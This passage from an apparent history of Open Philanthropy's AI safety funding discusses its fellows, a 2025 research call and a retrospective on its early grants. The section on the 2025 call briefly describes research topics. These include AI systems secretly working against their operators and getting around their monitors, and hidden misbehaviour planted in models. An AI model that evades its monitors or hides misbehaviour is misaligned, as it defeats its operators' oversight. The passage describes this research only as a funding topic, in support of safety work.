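- Johannes Treutlein wanted to develop models whose objectives carry over reliably to new situations.
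- Maksym Andriushchenko had helped to create RobustBench, a standard test of robustness.

Several of the fellows had supervisors whom the foundation had supported. Russell and Dragan advised Laidlaw, Liang was one of Qian Huang's two advisers, and Krueger supervised both Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar. This could mean that the field was growing, or that the foundation kept finding people through laboratories it already knew. The comparison with 2018 is also hard to interpret, because applicants may have become more interested in alignment or may have used the word more because it had come to help an application.

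### The return of adversarial research

In 2025 the foundation announced a much larger call, on which it expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas in five groups. One group is adversarial machine learning, which had been missing from the 2021 list. The foundation marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, including four of the five in this group.

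The research itself had changed a great deal since the days of altered pandas. One team tries to make an AI system obey a statement of safe behaviour with very high reliability, and another searches for cases in which it doesn't. The systems are now agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by themselves. The four favourite areas were:

- finding inputs that make an agent competently pursue a goal its developers clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that could turn up in ordinary use
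- testing whether AI systems that were secretly working against their operators could get around the people and software monitoring them
- planting hidden misbehaviour in a model, then checking whether standard alignment methods find or remove it
- developing alternatives to adversarial training

The fifth area was "robust unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a model.

The foundation wrote that adversarial testing of this kind was *necessary* to ensure that an AI system has a low probability of catastrophic failure. Its page on Liang's grant had left this direct link between robustness and catastrophe rather vague. The idea resembles Christiano's 2016 proposal for adversarial training. But the foundation also wrote that neither adversarial training nor the best of the other methods had produced agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals.

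Another favourite, from a different group, deals with bad behaviour too rare for random tests to find. The foundation wanted researchers to estimate the probability of such behaviour from a model's internal structure. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's proofs about small networks had a similar purpose.

The 2025 list suggests that people trained to find a model's worst behaviour had skills the foundation later wanted, which fits Dewey's argument for training researchers before anyone knew exactly which problems mattered. The list doesn't prove that the early grants were well chosen. Adversarial methods became useful for studying misaligned agents, but the work on defending image classifiers against tiny changes may not have contributed to that.

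The foundation also acknowledged that its list of topics favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well, and it did not claim that these were objectively the most important. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, although it said that many existing techniques would probably fail on such systems and that fundamental research was needed. It seems to have found the most ambitious work the hardest to judge, as it had with MIRI.

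The foundation still had much the same hopes for newcomers. It encouraged applications even from researchers who had hardly thought about the topics, and wrote that many people had switched into safety research in recent years and done work that made a difference. It also offered start-up money to new professors. The first step was a statement of only 300 words, so applying took little effort, though staff might later ask applicants to connect their project to the foundation's concerns. The foundation gave no figures for how many people had switched or why, so its observation supports the idea that researchers can change fields but doesn't show that grants cause them to.

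### The foundation's account of its early work

In their retrospective, Berger and Oehlsen justified the early focus on academics mainly by citing uncertainty. They quoted a 2020 post by Muehlhauser, who did not know whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower standards. This uncertainty is a good argument for funding research, but his example is about policy and doesn't explain why the money for technical work should go to eminent machine learning professors.

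Their account of the early years also leaves out legitimacy, which had been important to Karnofsky in 2016. They didn't say the original argument had been wrong, but they reported that concern about the worst risks had become much more common among experts, and that the heads of leading AI companies had called for catastrophic risk from AI to be a global priority. A funder has less need to spend money making the subject respectable once experts and company heads are raising it themselves.

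The retrospective was less positive about the number of researchers. It described a continuing severe shortage of talent and infrastructure, and compared the field with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. About eight years after Dewey's talk, building the field was still one of the foundation's main aims. This could mean that the early grants had trained too few people, or that AI had advanced so quickly that demand for researchers grew faster than any funder could meet it. The retrospective doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

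Berger and Oehlsen gave robustness a somewhat different purpose from the one it had in 2017, mentioning adversarial robustness as a way to stop users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. This would protect against misuse, whereas the early grants were meant to reduce the risk of accidents. The foundation's own technical call still included accidents, so it now had two reasons to fund the subject. Preventing misuse became a much stronger reason once millions of people could type requests into a capable model.

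Berger and Oehlsen also named Bengio, Hinton and Russell as prominent researchers who had turned their work towards AI safety. They did not claim Bengio as the great success of the faculty programme, although it had funded him years earlier. The foundation had already seen a significant overlap between his views and its own when it made the 2017 grant, so the grant didn't create his interest, though it may have helped to maintain it.

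The other two researchers make it even harder to credit Open Philanthropy's funding. Russell was working on the problem before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also turned to safety, though he received none of the ten main faculty grants. Rapid progress in AI could have influenced both him and Bengio, regardless of any foundation's funding.
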